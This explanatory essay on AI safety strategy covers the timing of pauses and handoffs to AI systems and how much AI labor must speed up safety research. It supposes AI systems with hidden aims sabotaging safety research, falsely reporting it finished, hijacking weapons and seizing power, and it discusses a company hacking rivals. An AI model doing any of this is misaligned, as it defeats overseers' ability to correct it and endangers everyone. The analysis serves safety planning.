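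In their 2026 roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen judged current AI systems better at coding and AI research than at safety work, though the two kinds of work overlap. They expect AI systems to be worse at tasks whose results are hard to measure, and suspect that good taste in safety research, a young and small field, is harder to learn from other training. This weakness may not extend to all conceptual work, since Carlsmith found frontier models decent at philosophy and better than most smart undergraduates.

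Poor research judgment in AI systems would hold back both capability and safety research, but it probably matters more for the ready date than for the own date. Capability researchers can often accept a change because it improved a score, even if they can't fully explain why. Safety researchers more often need to know what a result means and whether it will still hold for a more capable system.

A company could measure what share of its development work AI systems do, but that share would not equal the increase in speed. If AI systems did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, development would go only a third faster. The share of development work would help estimate the company's own date, but estimating the ready date would require knowing what share of safety research AI systems did and how much of that research the staff could use.

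Greenblatt and Larsen's judgment gives some support to Carlsmith's worry about "uneven capability arrival", which is that AI systems may learn to speed up capability research well before they can do the necessary safety research. But safety research also includes plenty of engineering, which AI systems can already help with. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can check with experiments, from conceptual work, which they can check mainly by thinking and arguing. He expects empirical research to be easier to automate, and would use it to work out how far to trust AI systems with conceptual work.

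### The range where a pause is most useful

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve safety work but can't yet take control from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can delay for only a limited time, he sees a good case for delaying in that range. Earlier delay gains little from AI labor, while later delay leaves people dependent on the AI systems choosing not to seize power.

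Such a range may not exist, because the abilities an AI system needs for radical improvements in safety may also be enough for it to take over. The range might also be too narrow to use. Suppose AI research would take 12 months to cross it at today's pace. If AI labor made that research 15 times as fast, developers would cross the range in 24 days, which is hardly long enough to notice they were in it and organize the work. They would then need a pause to get much benefit from the range.

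The range may differ by job. AI systems might become useful for negotiation or monitoring before they are useful for alignment research, and a developer could use them for those jobs first. Better precautions extend the range upward, so early security work can let developers use more capable systems later.

The case for saving restraint until that range assumes that using restraint early leaves less of it for later. Carlsmith points out that the opposite may be true, because governments and companies that practice slowing down early may find it easier later. He also understands why people distrust developers who race toward danger and promise to stop at the last moment. A company can address this distrust by setting its stopping point in advance and letting outsiders check whether the company has reached it.

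Another objection, from a reader of Carlsmith's essay, is that his simple model follows one developer, while humanity's survival depends on all of them. If the leading developer stops in the useful range, the benefit lasts only until a rival passes through that range. Before then, the leader's AI labor has to finish the safety work or help delay the rival.

### Workload divided by lead

How fast AI labor has to be depends on how much work remains and how long the developer can wait:

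**required speed-up = workload ÷ lead**

A 2026 post that reconstructs Greenblatt's reasoning supposes a workload that would take 25 to 125 years at human speed, mostly on conceptual problems, and a rival three months from an explosive acceleration of its AI research. AI systems would then have to do the work 100 to 500 times as fast as humans. Three more months would halve the required speedup.

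| Time available | Speed-up for 25 years of work | Speed-up for 125 years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 100 times | 500 times |
| 6 months | 50 times | 250 times |
| 1 year | 25 times | 125 times |
| 3 years | 8 times | 42 times |
| 10 years | 2.5 times | 12.5 times |

The post describes the range of 100 to 500 as an assumption and says the true figure might be only 10. Nobody knows how to measure the workload, because researchers don't know which problems they will have to solve. But whatever the workload is, doubling the time available halves the required speed.

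The post explains how AI labor could be fast enough. AI systems might think 50 times as fast as people. Going from 1,000 researchers to 100,000 might add a factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock another factor of three. The product is 1,500 to 3,000, well above the 500 needed, which leaves room for considerable wasted effort. Unlike extra staff, faster thinking also shortens serial work when the steps consist of thought.

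AI labor doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for a training run. If such waits make up just 1 percent of a 25-year workload, they take three months and use up the whole lead. For 125 years of work, the same 1 percent takes 15 months. A speed-up in the hundreds therefore requires nearly all the research to be thinking or very quick experiments.

Human review can also slow the work down. The post's guess is that AI labor might be only about ten times as fast as people if humans had to understand and approve its work. At that speed, 25 years of work takes two and a half years, and 125 years takes twelve and a half. A company with a three-month lead would have to trust its AI systems without checking most of their work. Governments that had arranged AI Futures Project's ten-year delay could check much of it, so the extra time would reduce the need to trust the AI systems as well as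 allow more research.

### When delay and AI labor replace each other

The amount of research done is roughly its speed multiplied by the time available. Research that would take a developer 24 months unaided would take six months at four times human speed, or three months at eight times. Delay and AI labor are substitutes here, because a developer with more of one needs less of the other.

They strengthen each other when the work is far from finished. Take a workload of 25 years, a three-month lead, and AI labor that is ten times as fast as people:

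| Change | Research done | Share of the 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5 years | 10% |
| Double the lead | 5 years | 20% |
| Double the speed | 5 years | 20% |
| Double both | 10 years | 40% |

Doubling the lead adds two and a half years' worth of research at the original speed and five years' worth at the doubled speed. So someone who expects AI labor to be very productive has more reason to want a delay, if the work would otherwise be unfinished. The argument that AI labor makes a slowdown unnecessary holds only if AI labor can finish the work in the time developers already have.

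The multiplication also fails in some cases. When the remaining steps are experiments that must be done in sequence, a longer delay helps but faster AI labor may not. When AI labor is too unreliable to use, a delay still gives human researchers more time, but the work proceeds only at human speed. If a company will not slow down at all, faster AI labor helps only in the months before the company crosses the threshold.

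AI labor can also help buy time for safety research. If early AI systems help build verification tools and governments then agree to a slowdown, later AI systems will have more time to do that research. This is a good reason to start work on verification before it seems urgent, since governments would have little time to negotiate if the tools were finished only in the last month of a lead.

### From preparation to handoff

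Greenblatt and Larsen divide the leading company's path into four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI systems speed up the labor in AI research at least threefold, or can do virtually all the work that a fairly senior research engineer at an AI company did in early 2025. They think that until then, AI systems don't directly pose major existential risks and can't transform safety research.

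In the next phase, the company uses AI labor on a large scale while its systems keep improving. Some of these systems might now be secretly working against the company and be capable enough to do serious damage. The company uses AI labor both to reduce that danger and to get more useful safety research. Greenblatt expects safety research to go about three times as fast on average, while the speed-up of capability labor rises from 3x to 15x.

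The company then pauses once its AI systems are capable enough to take over safety research, if they can also be trusted with it. These systems would have to be able to automate both capability research and safety research, possibly after some narrow improvements. Larsen estimates, with uncertainty, that they would speed up capability work by a factor of 5 to 100 at that point. The range is wide because AI systems may be much worse at conceptual safety research than at coding, so a developer might have to wait for very capable systems to get ones that are good enough at both.

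Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that more capable systems would help much during the pause. People would still have to understand the research before relying on it, so the systems would spend more time waiting for them. More capable systems might also be better at hiding bad aims. The company therefore stops at the lowest capability level that would be enough. Greenblatt and Larsen would continue past that level if smarter systems could speed up the research without the company losing control, or if the company had very good reason to trust them.

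The last phase begins with the handoff, after which the AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle risks from outside the company, and make the strategic decisions. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" more narrowly, for the point when people no longer play a meaningful role in the safety or quality of automated alignment research. He stresses that AI systems could do research as well as the best human experts before that point, while people still supervised them, so automating the research doesn't by itself require giving up control over it.

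Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, explains that after the handoff, the AI systems would still need time to align each generation of successors while keeping up with rivals. It tentatively gives them a better than 90 percent chance of managing this with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, if they start out well enough aligned and competent. That condition is demanding, and most of the danger may come from failing to meet it. In a discussion of *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, one contributor would aim for more than three years before competition forces developers to build systems far beyond human level, which would leave far more room for mistakes than a one-month lead.

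The AI systems could extend their own lead by helping governments reach an agreement, arguing for new laws or sabotaging adversaries. They could also share safety methods that would help rivals cross the threshold safely, if the rivals used them. Redwood Research therefore thinks a company can hand off before it has enough time for all the remaining work, if its AI systems can keep gaining more time. The plan then depends less on the original lead, but it gives a lot of political and perhaps military influence to systems that people can no longer supervise closely.

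Handing off early also carries a risk that calculations of speed and time leave out. If the systems have bad aims, a catastrophe one month into the lead would prevent anything that might have helped in the following five months, such as an agreement, drastic government action or a setback for the rival. Time before the handoff is valuable partly because people might find a way to avoid it.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to keep scaling for too long and to delay a formal handoff because the companies want people to stay involved. Control would then pass to AI systems gradually, as people became too slow to follow what was happening, without anyone deciding that the systems deserved it.

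### Weapons and sabotage

Using AI labor for weapons is one of the most dangerous ways to extend a lead. Greenblatt and Larsen call it "obviously dangerous for the usual reasons" and add that AI systems might hijack the weapons. Developers trying to gain time to study a system could give it access to drones when it could otherwise only write research papers. Carlsmith also describes military enforcement as one of the scariest uses of AI for safety.

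Weapons research could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that adversaries may take extreme preventive action against the United States if they see its AI development as a severe enough threat, even if AI could never give it the dominance they fear. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

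Their argument applies especially to missile defenses meant to weaken another country's nuclear deterrent. A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack early or speed up its own AI program, and little reason to admit inspectors. Military work could therefore undo the gains from verification work. Military work is easier to justify when it supports an agreement both sides have accepted, for example by making it possible to disable an illegal data center without attacking anything else.

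Greenblatt and Larsen say a leading company might prevent dangerous superintelligence by hacking its competitors or even taking over the world. They mention these as ways the race could end, not as steps every responsible company should take. A company that did either would be deciding for everyone else, without a law or a vote, and its judgment that this was necessary might come partly from its own AI systems.

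### Trusting the AI that does the work

AI systems with bad aims could do good capability research while sabotaging safety research, which Carlsmith calls differential sabotage. Such systems would want more capable successors that shared their aims, and would not want people to discover those aims. Greenblatt and Larsen think the most serious threat before a handoff is hidden aims planted in future models, followed by sabotage of safety work, and then by AI systems gaining political power inside and outside the company.

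If AI systems sabotage safety research, the ready date could look earlier than it is. In the first worked example, safety work would be good enough in month 24. If AI systems falsely report that they have finished it by month 12, and the developer believes them and crosses the threshold, the developer will think its margin is zero. But if the real work is no further along, the margin is still −12 months. The developer might have slowed down without those reports, so useless safety research can be worse than none.

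Honest mistakes could have the same effect. An AI system might write a convincing but wrong argument because training rewarded it for convincing people. Carlsmith worries about this most in conceptual research, where human experts often disagree about which work is good. He is less worried about checking AI labor in forecasting, computer security or chip monitoring.

The jobs that AI systems can do under reliable checks are therefore not always the ones that help most directly. Researchers can test a verification tool by trying to break it, and they can check a demonstration of risk by repeating it. Producing either one requires less trust in the AI system, but neither delays anything until people with power act. Safety research can bring the ready date forward without a treaty, but some of its most important results may be the hardest to check.

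A handoff requires even more trust. The contributor to the discussion of *The Checklist* would want to trust AI systems at least as much as well-regarded people, in both their judgment and their alignment. Besides ruling out that the systems were plotting against anyone, people would also need to trust them to try their best on questions where nobody could tell whether they had, including how much more time the systems needed before building something more capable.
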